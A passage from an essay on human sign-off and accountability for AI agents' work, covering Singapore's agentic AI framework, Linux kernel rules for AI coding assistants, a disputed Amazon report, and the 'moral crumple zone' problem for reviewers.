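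In January 2026, the Singapore government agency IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. One of its main parts, "Make humans meaningfully accountable", covers how to allocate responsibilities and design human oversight. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says that organisations should define significant checkpoints at which a human has to approve. *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, adds that these checkpoints include high-stakes and irreversible actions, and that organisations should regularly audit whether the oversight works. Conventus Law notes that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

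The most concrete rule comes from the programmers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every change to the kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line naming the person who submits it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line. The human who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* traces the rule to a 2025 meeting where maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable.

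The sign-off line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, not that the code works. But the same document also requires an assistant that looks for bugs to try to reproduce each nontrivial one, build and verify its fix, and report explicitly what it could not build, test or reproduce. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. The assistant must never send anything itself. A company could adopt most of these rules for its own agents with few changes.

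A fourth rule, reported at Amazon, may never have existed. In March 2026, after several failures of the company's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that it would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, repeats the report and Amazon's denial. Amazon says the claim that it introduced new approval requirements is false. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites an internal note obtained by CNBC about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site, which could have meant many things other than requiring a sign-off.

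Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. A senior colleague might have known that the page was outdated, but if she had received only the finished change and a request to approve it, she might not have asked where the advice came from. Limiting how far one engineer's mistake can spread would have helped whether or not anyone signed off.

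### Does a signature only move the blame?

Such rules can turn the person who signs off into what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had suddenly received control of an aircraft that automation normally flew.

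The manager could end up in the same position. Suppose she receives 112 green ticks at five o'clock on Friday, can't read the scripts behind them, knows her director wants the old database gone by Monday, and signs. If customer records are lost, the company can hold her responsible, although her signature had no effect on the migration. The research on reviewers strengthens this objection. If a company knows that people catch about one dangerous command in seven and still makes an employee answer for every command, it is asking her to take the blame for errors it expects her to miss.

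There is also a good case for naming one person to sign off. When a whole team accepts the work, each member can assume that another has checked it. A named person has a reason to demand evidence before she signs, while she can still refuse. Customers who receive a wrong invoice can also find out who approved it. In a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants made fewer errors through automation bias. The participants were students doing a laboratory task, so the study is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a manager with a deadline. But accountability can evidently make people check more carefully when closer checking would help.

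Most of the dispute depends on that proviso. Holding someone accountable is useful if they have the time, evidence, knowledge and power to reach a different decision; otherwise it is mainly a way to assign blame. A company can't tell whether someone has these things from a policy that only lists their job title and the word "responsible".

A company can test whether the manager who signs off notices errors in the evidence. Airports test their staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. The data team could occasionally put a false pass into an evidence file, tell the manager as soon as she has decided, and make sure that nobody acts on the file in between. If she misses most of the false passes, the company should first change the file and her workload. If she has signed 200 files and refused none, the agent may be excellent, but the company should find out whether she felt able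 to refuse.

The people who set the conditions for the manager's review should share responsibility. The head of the data team can sign that the checks ran as described, and whoever set the deadline can sign for it. The manager still accepts or refuses the work as a whole, so she remains responsible for that decision. If she asks for two days to inspect the customer load and her director gives her an hour, the record should contain her request, his answer and his name.
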